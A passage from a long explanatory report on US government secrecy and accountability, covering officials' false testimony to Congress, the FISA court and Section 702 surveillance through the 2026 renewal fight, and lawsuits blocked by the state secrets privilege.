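Several officials also gave Congress false answers. On 14 October 1986, the House Intelligence Committee asked Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state, whether any foreign government was helping to supply the Contras. Abrams denied a report about Saudi Arabia. When the chairman asked whether reports about other governments would also be false, he said, "Yes, it is also false." Two months earlier, in London, Abrams had asked an official from Brunei for $10 million for the Contras. Brunei had sent the money, but it went to a stranger's bank account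 because someone had written down the wrong account number.

| Official | In court | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McFarlane, national security adviser until 1985 | Pleaded guilty to four counts of withholding information from Congress | Pardon, 1992 |
| John Poindexter, national security adviser, 1985–86 | Jury convicted him of five felonies, including obstructing Congress and making false statements to it | Appeals court reversed the convictions, 1991 |
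| Oliver North, White House aide | Jury convicted him of three felonies, including helping to obstruct Congress | Appeals court set the convictions aside, 1990; case ended, 1991 |
| Clair George, head of the CIA's clandestine service | Jury convicted him of two felonies for lying to Congress | Pardon before sentencing, 1992 |
| Elliott Abrams, assistant secretary of state | Pleaded guilty to two counts of withholding information from Congress | Pardon, 1992 |
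| Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense | Prosecutors charged him with perjury and false statements | Pardon before trial, 1992 |

In 1987 Congress gave North and Poindexter immunity for what they said in televised hearings, because it wanted the public to hear from them quickly. North testified that he had misled Congress. Prosecutors tried to build their cases without the testimony, but the appeals court overturned both men's convictions because the testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses.

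President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, issued six pardons on Christmas Eve 1992. He described the prosecutions as "the criminalization of policy differences". That description fits cases like Abrams's poorly, because officials can disagree with Congress about Nicaragua without giving it false information. Bush also had a personal interest in the pardons, since Weinberger's trial might have produced evidence about what Bush had known.

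### James Clapper and the telephone records

At a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". "No, sir," Clapper replied. Wyden asked, "It does not?" Clapper said, "Not wittingly," and added that the agency might sometimes collect such data inadvertently.

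The NSA was deliberately collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls under Section 215. Wyden knew this from classified briefings, and his office had sent Clapper the question the day before. His office also gave Clapper a chance to correct his answer after the hearing, but Clapper did not do so until Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the program that June.

Clapper then gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. He told a television interviewer that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could, which suggests he had understood the question and was protecting a secret. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" because he had not been thinking of Section 215. The second explanation is possible but hard to believe, given the advance notice.

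The committee had already received briefings on the program, so Clapper's answer misled mainly the public and the rest of Congress. Wyden could not correct him without revealing classified information. Some House members asked the Justice Department to investigate, but it never charged Clapper, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff began studying the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They worked in a building the CIA had leased, on computers it had supplied, and the agency had agreed to stay out of the part of the network where they kept their work. On those computers they found drafts of an internal CIA review that they thought contradicted the agency's official response to their study. CIA officials suspected the staff should not have had the drafts, and in January 2014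 agency employees searched the Senate side of the network.

Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairwoman, described the search in a Senate floor speech on 11 March 2014 and said it might have violated the Constitution. At a public event the same day, CIA director John Brennan answered a question about claims that his agency had hacked into the committee's computers by saying, "Nothing could be further from the truth."

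The CIA's inspector general reported that July that five employees had improperly gained access to the Senate staff's files, and that some had also read the staff's emails. He found that three of the employees were not candid when his office questioned them. He also concluded that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider charges against the Senate staff.

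Brennan apologised to Feinstein and to the committee's senior Republican. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side, and a review panel that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment for the five employees. Brennan had not made his denial to Congress, so the laws on lying to Congress did not cover it. The word "hacking" also gave him a partial defence, because the CIA ran the network and had not broken in from outside, although it had looked through the private files of the people investigating it.

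### Why prosecutors rarely charge anyone

A witness who knowingly says something false to Congress under oath commits perjury. A witness who hasn't taken an oath can still break the false statements law, which since 1996 has expressly covered investigations and reviews by congressional committees. Obstructing a congressional inquiry is also a crime. All three crimes carry up to five years in prison. Refusing to answer a committee's question is a misdemeanour, and prosecutors used that charge against both Helms and Abrams.

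Perjury and false statement cases usually depend on whether prosecutors can prove that the witness knew the answer was false. This can be hard when the witness says he forgot or misunderstood. Prosecutors must also show that the falsehood mattered to the inquiry.

A misleading answer may not be perjury if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had his own. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not perjury, because the lawyer should have asked again. Senators often have only a few minutes each for questions, so a careful official may need to evade only one or two from each senator.

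A prosecution can end because the government won't release classified evidence. Prosecutors charged Joseph Fernandez, a CIA station chief in Costa Rica, with lying to investigators about Iran-Contra. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed certain classified information for his defence, the attorney general refused to release it, and the court dismissed the case in 1989.

Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness who misled it, but the department decides whether to bring charges. Its leaders serve the president, who may have wanted the witness to keep the secret. Judges appointed the independent counsel who brought the Iran-Contra cases, but Congress let the law that allowed such appointments expire in 1999. Loyalty does not explain every decision not to prosecute, though. The time limit for charging Clapper ran out in March 2018, more than a year into Trump's first term,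 when the department had little reason to protect him.

### Charges against former officials in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department began bringing these cases more readily after Trump returned to office in 2025. That September a grand jury indicted James Comey, the FBI director Trump had fired in 2017, for making a false statement and obstructing Congress. The charges concerned his 2020 Senate testimony, in which he denied authorising leaks to reporters. Daily Maverick's *Former FBI chief Comey charged as Trump ramps up campaign against critics* (2025) reports that career prosecutors had written a memo saying the evidence was too weak. The chief federal prosecutor in the district resigned after angering Trump by doubting the case. The grand jury rejected a third proposed charge.

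A judge dismissed the indictment of former FBI Director James Comey because the new chief prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, had been serving unlawfully, so no jury considered whether he had lied. In October 2026 prosecutors filed new charges accusing him of disclosing national defense information in 2016, according to Scripps News' *Justice Department files new charges against former FBI Director James Comey*. He says he is innocent.

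In October 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the Justice Department to prosecute Brennan for allegedly lying to Congress about the role of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, in an intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election (Fox News, *Bondi confirms DOJ has received criminal referral alleging Brennan perjury*, 2026). John Ratcliffe, by then the CIA's director, had already asked the department to prosecute Brennan over allegations of a broader conspiracy. In March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to give prosecutors classified records, including the transcript of an interview with Brennan. Rabinowitz (2026) reported in *Federal prosecutors to get classified House documents in Brennan probe* that career prosecutors in Miami did not think the case was strong. Brennan denies the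 allegations, and by mid-November prosecutors had told his lawyers that he was a target but had not charged him, according to the Associated Press (2026).

In October 2026 the Justice Department charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with lying in 2023 interviews with the House Judiciary Committee about how much they knew of the FBI's investigations into Hunter Biden, the son of former president Joe Biden. Mundo Now's *Former FBI Officials Charged With Lying to Congress About Hunter Biden* (2026) shows that some of their answers were qualified, such as Floris's "At least not to me" and Benavides's "I have no direct knowledge of that". Benavides answered another question without qualification, saying "Absolutely not".

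On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui dismissed the case for lack of probable cause. IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Suffers Court Setback as Judge Dismisses Case* reports that he found some of the statements accurate and said others could have been mistakes or lapses of memory. He also called the case "weaponization". KJZZ's *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel ordered the investigation the day after Trump gave a televised speech urging the FBI to investigate. In his written opinion, which Zuesse (2026) excerpted online, Faruqui warned that the false statements law is easiest to abuse when a government uses it against "its perceived enemies".

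The Justice Department replied that the ruling seemed to put senior officials beyond accountability for lying to Congress. Faruqui had held a hearing over several days and found this case weak; the objection would be fair if judges were refusing to hear strong ones. Prosecutors can still ask a grand jury to indict Floris and Benavides. A stronger concern is that officials who think a later administration may search their old testimony for crimes have good reason to tell Congress as little as possible, even when the truth would do no harm.

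## The surveillance court and mass surveillance after 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of eleven federal judges. Congress designed it in 1978 to rule on individual wiretaps, but since 2004 it has also approved programs that collected messages or call records from millions of people. Like the congressional committees, the court depends on officials to tell it the truth, and its opinions record several occasions when they did not.

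The chief justice alone picks the surveillance court's judges from among sitting federal trial judges, and each serves a single seven-year term. The court began with seven judges, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001.

### From suspicion to wiretap

To tap the Ohio chip trader's phone, an FBI agent first writes down the evidence against him. Justice Department lawyers turn it into an application, an FBI official swears to the facts, and the attorney general or a senior deputy approves it. The application then goes to a judge, who hears only the government's side. It must explain why the FBI believes the trader is an agent of a foreign power and uses that phone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). It must also set out how the FBI will limit what it keeps about other Americans.

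The judge can sign the order if there is probable cause to believe both claims about the trader. For an ordinary search warrant, police must instead show that they will probably find evidence of a crime. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the judge can renew it.

Most of the argument between the Justice Department and the surveillance court takes place before the formal application. The department usually sends a draft about a week ahead, and the court's lawyers phone with questions. If the judge seems likely to refuse, the department can add evidence, narrow the request or drop it.

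The trader will probably never learn about the wiretap. The government has to notify him only if it uses the evidence against him in a legal proceeding, whereas the target of a criminal wiretap normally gets notice after it ends. Mistakes in an application to the surveillance court are therefore seldom discovered.

### How often the court refuses

Between 1979 and 2012 the government made nearly 34,000 applications to the surveillance court, which turned down eleven. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in letters to the Senate in 2013 that these figures counted only final applications. In a three-month count that year, 24.4 percent of the matters before the court changed substantively after its questions. He also pointed out that ordinary judges had refused only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012.

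The courts now publish their own figures, which count an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the judge would refuse. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It approved 1,147 as written and 391 with changes, denied 50 in part and rejected 26 outright. The judges still rejected only 1.6 percent of the applications outright, but they altered or refused more than a quarter.

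Walton's reply answers the charge that judges simply sign what they receive. It doesn't show that the facts in the applications were true, and the judges have no investigators to check them.

### Approving rules instead of targets

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the court each year for approval under Section 702. It describes the kind of intelligence they want and includes rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected data. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It can approve the certification and rules for up to a year or order the government to fix them. The approved subjects are counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches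 Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026).

NSA analysts then pick the targets. These must be foreigners whom the analysts reasonably believe to be abroad, but the analysts don't have to suspect them of anything. A clerk in a foreign trade ministry could qualify. Officials estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). If a target exchanges emails with a cousin in Chicago, the NSA also collects the cousin's messages to the target.

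### The program of October 2001

The warrantless program that Senator Rockefeller questioned in 2003 began on 4 October 2001. President Bush let the NSA intercept international calls and emails if it had reason to link one party to terrorism. He also let the agency collect records of calls and emails in bulk, including domestic ones. The 1978 act required court orders for much of this. Bush renewed the authorisation roughly every 45 days.

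John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first opinions declaring the program lawful. He was then the only person in that office who knew about it, and the vice president's lawyer would not let the NSA's lawyers read Yoo's reasoning. The surveillance court's presiding judge learned of the program in early 2002, but his colleagues were not told.

New Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2004 that the bulk collection of internet records had no adequate legal basis. In March James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the program. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of Comey's. He backed down on the internet records only after Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. The administration then moved the program under court orders one part at a time.

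| What the NSA collected | First court approval | Legal basis | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet records in bulk | July 2004 | A provision for tracing whom a device contacts | NSA ended it in 2011 |
| Telephone records in bulk | May 2006 | Section 215 of the Patriot Act | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| Contents of international messages | January 2007 | The 1978 act, then new laws in 2007 and 2008 | Continues under Section 702 |

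The move to court orders for message contents soon ran into trouble. One judge approved a broad order in January 2007, but a second judge read the law more narrowly that spring, and the NSA lost coverage of some foreign targets. The administration went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 the next year. The surveillance appeals court upheld warrantless collection under the temporary law. *Intelligence court unseals wiretapping decision*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, notes that this was only the court's second major ruling in thirty years. The court ruled so rarely partly because people cannot appeal surveillance orders they don't know about.

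### How "relevant" came to cover everyone

Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records, such as a suspect's hotel bill, if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation. The government interpreted relevance more broadly than most readers would. It argued that nearly every American call record was relevant to its terrorism investigations, because analysts could not know in advance which records would reveal a link and so needed to search them all.

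The court approved the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006 and renewed the orders about every 90 days. The program gathered the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. By the summer of 2013, fourteen judges had approved it 34 times, but none had written an opinion explaining why all the records were relevant. The first such opinion came in August 2013, after Edward Snowden had given reporters one of the orders. That order covered part of Verizon, but the program reached all the major telephone companies and had run secretly for nearly a decade, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

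The government's best argument was that the court strictly limited how analysts could use the phone records. But those limits came from court orders the public couldn't read, and the word "relevant" in the statute no longer restricted what the NSA could collect. A majority of the privacy board rejected the government's reading in 2014, as did a federal appeals court in 2015. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said he had never meant Section 215 to allow bulk collection.

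### Three hops from one number

Analysts searched the telephone records by contact chaining. They began with a number that they had reasonable suspicion of linking to a terrorist group, then looked at everyone it had contacted, everyone those people had contacted, and one step beyond that. The privacy board illustrated the effect by supposing that each number has 75 contacts:

- First hop: 75 numbers.
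- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
- Third hop: 5,625 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

This assumes that no two people know the same person, so in a close community the real total would be smaller. It could be much larger if the chain passed through a number that many people call, such as a voicemail service, although the NSA tried to remove those. In 2012 the agency started from fewer than 300 numbers. If each chain had reached 420,000 numbers with no overlap, the total would have been about 120 million.

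The results went into a separate database, which analysts could search without showing new grounds for suspicion. In January 2014 President Obama cut the chain to two hops and asked the court to approve each starting number.

### PRISM, upstream and collection abroad

Snowden's documents also revealed the two main ways the NSA collects messages under Section 702. In PRISM, the government gives an American internet company an identifier such as an email address, and the company hands over the account's messages. An NSA slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, several of which denied it. According to later official descriptions, the government sends requests for particular accounts, which supports the companies' denials.

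In upstream collection, telecommunications companies help the NSA pick out targets' messages as they cross the internet's main cables. This involves scanning a great deal of other people's traffic. According to Grayer's *FISA* (2026), the privacy board referred in 2023 to another "highly sensitive technique", which the government had first received permission to use in 2022.

Some of the programs Snowden revealed never came before the court. For example, the NSA and its British counterpart tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The 1978 act mainly covers collection inside the country or aimed at Americans. Executive Order 12333 governs most of the NSA's other work abroad.

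### What the judges found in 2009 and 2011

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing new telephone records each day with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them met the court's standard of suspicion, although the NSA had assured the judges that all of them did.

That March, Walton wrote that the privacy safeguards had been violated so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the NSA seek permission for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. The NSA explained that no one there had a complete technical understanding of the system, so the mistake was probably not a deliberate lie. But for almost three years the judges had relied on descriptions from people who did not fully understand the system.

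In October 2011 another presiding judge, John Bates, held that the NSA's rules for handling bundled messages in upstream collection violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Messages sometimes travel in bundles, for instance when someone loads a page showing an entire inbox, and the NSA took the whole bundle if one message mentioned a target's address. It was collecting as many as 56,000 messages a year between people who were all in the United States. Bates also noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program.

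The NSA wrote stricter rules, Bates approved them that November, and the agency later deleted the older material. In 2012, as Sanchez recounted in *Your First Amendment Rights Violated*, officials admitted that the court had at least once found some collection "unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment." They released the court's opinion in August 2013.

### 278,000 improper searches

A query is a search of messages the agencies have already collected. The FBI may look for an American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. For years its computers searched Section 702 data by default, along with other files, so some agents may not have realised they were searching it.

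In an April 2022 opinion that the government released a year later, Judge Rudolph Contreras described more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules. Agents had looked up 133 people connected with the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 Capitol riot, and crime victims. One analyst, who thought foreigners were trying to influence a congressional campaign, searched for 19,000 of its donors, but only eight of the search terms had a strong enough foreign link to justify the search.

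Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread" but approved another year of collection, partly because the FBI had begun to change its system. He warned that he might have to restrict FBI staff's access if the changes failed. The figure of 278,000 searches comes from Contreras's ruling, not from the secret 2026 ruling to which Macon (2026) attributes it in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*.

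### The Carter Page applications

The court's ordinary wiretap procedure has also failed. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four judges each approved an application for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the four applications contained seventeen significant errors and omissions.

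The FBI had relied heavily on the Steele dossier and failed to tell the court about reasons to doubt it. It also left out that Page had been an approved CIA contact and had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to say that Page had not been a source. He later pleaded guilty and received probation. The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four orders had been invalid. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he did not accept the agents' explanations for the errors.

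The inspector general examined 29 other applications to learn whether the Page case was unusual. He found errors or unsupported statements in all 25 for which the FBI could produce the supporting files. The department's review later judged only two of the errors important and concluded that neither would have changed the result. Page's applications therefore look worse than average, though careless paperwork was common.

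Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that requiring a judge's approval was useful even in these cases, because it gave investigators a sworn statement to check, which let them count the errors. A search of stored messages usually leaves only a log entry.

### What Congress changed in 2015

The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection. The telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's permission to obtain those within two hops of a suspect's number. In 2017 the agency had orders for only 40 targets but still received more than 534 million records, many of them duplicates. In 2018 it began deleting all the records it had received since 2015 because companies had sent some it wasn't allowed to have. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

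The 2015 act also let outsiders argue before the court. Judges must appoint an independent lawyer when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find it inappropriate. These lawyers have security clearances but represent no client and cannot appeal.

Outside lawyers have made some difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was wrongly refusing to keep separate records of its searches for Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed that the FBI's procedures broke the law, and the appeals court upheld the recordkeeping requirement in 2019. But outside lawyers rarely take part in routine wiretap cases such as Page's, where missing facts are a greater danger than new legal questions.

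Congress also told the government to review the court's significant opinions for release. According to the digital rights group EFF, a judge still let the government withhold six older opinions in full after officials claimed that releasing even one word would endanger national security.

### The 2024 law and the missing searches

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules for FBI searches. Agents had to record a reason for each search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department had to audit the searches. An amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress also widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told Congress that the range was now "dizzying".

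The FBI's count of its searches for Americans had already dropped steeply after it stopped searching Section 702 data by default.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures for recent years are incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted or audited, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which draws on a court opinion from March 2025. An agent could open a foreign chip trader's messages, which the rules allow, and then filter them to show only those exchanged with the man in Ohio. The agent would then read an American's messages without entering a search that the system records as one. The FBI switched off this "participants filter" in March 2025, then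 restored it with changes the Justice Department had approved, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați* (2026).

The administration says the safeguards work. A March 2026 fact sheet put FBI compliance on searches for Americans at 98.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the rate was over 99 percent and that the bureau had started a continuous double audit, Homeland Security News Wire reports. The Justice Department's inspector general found a rate of 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025. But he found the FBI's audit office understaffed and would not say that the problems were "entirely in the past".

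Congressman Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, sees the 2024 law as a success and wrote that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since it passed (Himes, 2026). That may be right, and the large fall in ordinary searches is probably real, but an audit of recorded searches can't reveal misuse in unrecorded ones.

### The sealed opinion of 17 March 2026

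On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued another opinion on Section 702, which the government had not published by early December. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, reproduces a letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, confirmed the opinion's existence and date. The public knows of its contents only through press reports and other senators' descriptions.

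According to those reports, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* says that the judge still approved another year of collection. *The New York Times* reported that the court counted filtering results down to one American's messages as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Brennan Center, relying on press accounts, says that the NSA and CIA used similar tools. Later reports said the Justice Department was appealing, but no outcome is public.

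Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He put the details in a classified letter that senators could read in a secure office. He has read the opinion, and his past warnings about secret surveillance have generally proved accurate, but he is also the Senate's leading opponent of renewing Section 702 without a warrant requirement.

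Cotton and Warner had asked for the opinion by 15 May. The law gave the administration until 13 September, 180 days after the ruling, to release it or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote to senators in July that he expected to meet the deadline. When the administration missed it, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November and the names of those responsible. The White House, the Justice Department and the DNI's office did not respond to WIRED's questions about the delay. Parts of the opinion may well need to stay secret, but that would not explain why the administration did not publish even a summary.

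### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. In April, the House had passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191. The bill did not include a warrant requirement, but it did include an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June, the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Most Democrats would not support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to Trump, was acting director of national intelligence.

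Companies must still obey the government's orders until the court's last approval expires on 17 March 2027, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Jay Clayton, who has since replaced Pulte, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected. But he and two other senior officials told Congress that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. The officials have a stronger case about the period after March, when the government would generally need a separate order for each target. It could not seek hundreds of thousands of orders, and many targets would not meet the legal test anyway.

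The main dispute is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search already collected communications for an American's messages. Supporters of the present rules compare such a search to looking up a tax return the government already holds. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Federal judges in New York have disagreed. Critics reply that the government never had to justify reading the American's messages, because it targeted only a foreigner.

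Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which gives supporters of Section 702 a reason to renew it before January. Himes told Republicans to "take the win that's on the table", because a Democratic Congress would write a very different law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden opposes renewal in this session without major reforms and has never felt so close to winning them. Several senators want to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Twenty-seven civil society groups object to this because legislators who want a warrant requirement could then vote for one only by rejecting the whole military package.

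Congress had not passed a renewal by 4 December, and its session was due to end two weeks later. In June, Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley had asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that the lapse would otherwise end.

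## Why lawsuits against secret programs fail

Anyone who thinks a secret program is illegal can sue in an ordinary federal court, where a judge hears both sides, but these suits usually end before the judge decides whether the program was legal. Plaintiffs must first show standing, meaning that the program caused them a concrete injury of their own. The proof is usually classified, and the state secrets privilege lets the government keep it out of the case.

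A Muslim charity in Oregon, the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, ran into both barriers. While the Treasury Department was freezing its assets, officials accidentally gave the charity a Top Secret document that allegedly proved the NSA had intercepted its communications under President Bush's warrantless program. The charity sued. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) recounts that an appeals court read the document in private in 2007 and held that the privilege covered it. Although the charity's lawyers had also read the document, they could not use it to prove that the NSA had spied on the charity, so the charity had no standing.

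### How the government claims the privilege

To invoke the state secrets privilege, the head of the department that controls the information must consider it personally and sign a formal claim. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, and it can step into a lawsuit between private parties to claim it. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose something that should stay secret for national security.

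When the government invokes the state secrets privilege, how closely the judge examines the claim depends partly on how much the plaintiff needs the evidence. Some judges read the evidence in private, while others accept an official's sworn description of it. If the judge upholds the claim, the evidence is excluded, however much the plaintiff needs it.

The Justice Department added its own rules for invoking the state secrets privilege in 2009. A committee reviews each request to invoke it, and the attorney general must approve the request. Officials may not use the privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But these rules are department policy, so a later attorney general can change them.

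### The accident report in Reynolds

The modern state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Three civilian engineers were among the nine dead, and their widows sued the Air Force for negligence. When they asked for its accident report, the Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so he treated the negligence as proven and awarded damages.

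The Supreme Court reversed that decision without reading the report. It reasoned that the widows could question the three surviving crew members, whom the Air Force had offered to make available. The widows then settled for 75 percent of the original award.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered the one about her father's crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentioned secret electronic equipment but gave no details about it, and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash. The Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires.

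The families asked the courts to reopen the settlement because, they said, the Air Force had deceived the judges. The Air Force secretary had sworn that the plane carried confidential equipment and that "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would do harm. Much of the case depended on what "its" referred to. The families took it to mean the equipment, which the report hardly mentioned, while the government took it to mean the whole bomber, whose workings the report plainly described.

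In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005) accepted the government's reading for a unanimous appeals court. He thought a mission more naturally belonged to an airplane than to a piece of equipment, and pointed out that the widows had read the sentence the same way in their own brief to the Supreme Court. Since the statement could be true, it was not perjury, and without perjury there was no fraud on the court.

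In that ruling, the court held the families to an extremely demanding standard for reopening a final judgment and did not decide whether releasing the report in 1950 would have harmed anyone. The government could point to a few details that might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the squadron's name and the altitude the tests required. But a judge could have blacked out those lines and given the widows the pages about the engine.

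### Excluding evidence or ending the case

When the state secrets privilege excludes evidence, the plaintiff can sometimes continue with what is left. Judges dismiss the whole case if the plaintiff can't prove it without the secret, or if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defence. In *Halkin v. Helms*, for example, people whom the CIA had targeted could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. Judges also dismiss cases in which secrets are so central that any trial would risk exposing them, and this ground is the most disputed.

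Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said Macedonian officials handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan. He said he was beaten, drugged and held in a small cell before the agency released him in Albania. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed his suit, although newspapers had already covered his story widely. The court held that he could not prove his claims, and the defendants could not answer them, without revealing how the CIA organised its work.

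Five men who said the CIA had sent them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a company they said had planned the flights. In 2009, a panel of three judges ruled that the state secrets privilege excluded only specific evidence and that the case could continue. A larger panel of the same court reversed that ruling six to five in 2010. It criticised the reasoning in El-Masri's case but saw "no feasible way" to litigate the company's alleged liability without an unjustifiable risk of revealing state secrets.

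Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had held at secret sites abroad, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for Polish prosecutors investigating his alleged torture in Poland. A former Polish president had acknowledged that Poland hosted a CIA site, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it did. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege, reasoning that confirmation by an insider would remove any doubt about the site and could damage other countries' trust in the CIA. It ordered the lower courts to dismiss the request.

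The argument for protecting allies' trust has some merit, since foreign agencies notice whether the United States keeps its promises even after a secret leaks. It was weaker in this case because the Polish authorities were themselves seeking the evidence. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was privileged, but would have let Zubaydah ask about his treatment without mentioning Poland. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, writing that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens".

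*FBI v. Fazaga* began with Craig Monteilh, an FBI informant in southern California who posed as a convert to Islam. He talked so much about jihad and violence at a mosque in Irvine that a community leader reported him to the FBI, according to a news report on the Constitutional Accountability Center's site. Three Muslim men sued, saying the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. The trial judge dismissed those claims in 2012 under the state secrets privilege, which he wrote "may unfortunately mean the sacrifice of individual liberties", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*.

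An appeals court revived the suit. The 1978 surveillance act requires judges to review secret surveillance files in private when someone challenges the legality of the surveillance, and the court held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2022, but left open whether the case had to end. The appeals court then ruled that the case did not have to end yet, because the government had not shown that the secret evidence would give it a valid defence. The government replied that judges should not use privileged evidence to decide who is right.

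The Supreme Court avoided that question too. In April 2026 it set the ruling aside and sent the case back to the trial court, after the government reported that Monteilh had withdrawn his claims of religious targeting. He now says he organised the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026).

### Five assumptions in Clapper v. Amnesty

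Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in July 2008. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the NSA might well target, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, had a client whose calls and emails the government had already intercepted in the thousands.

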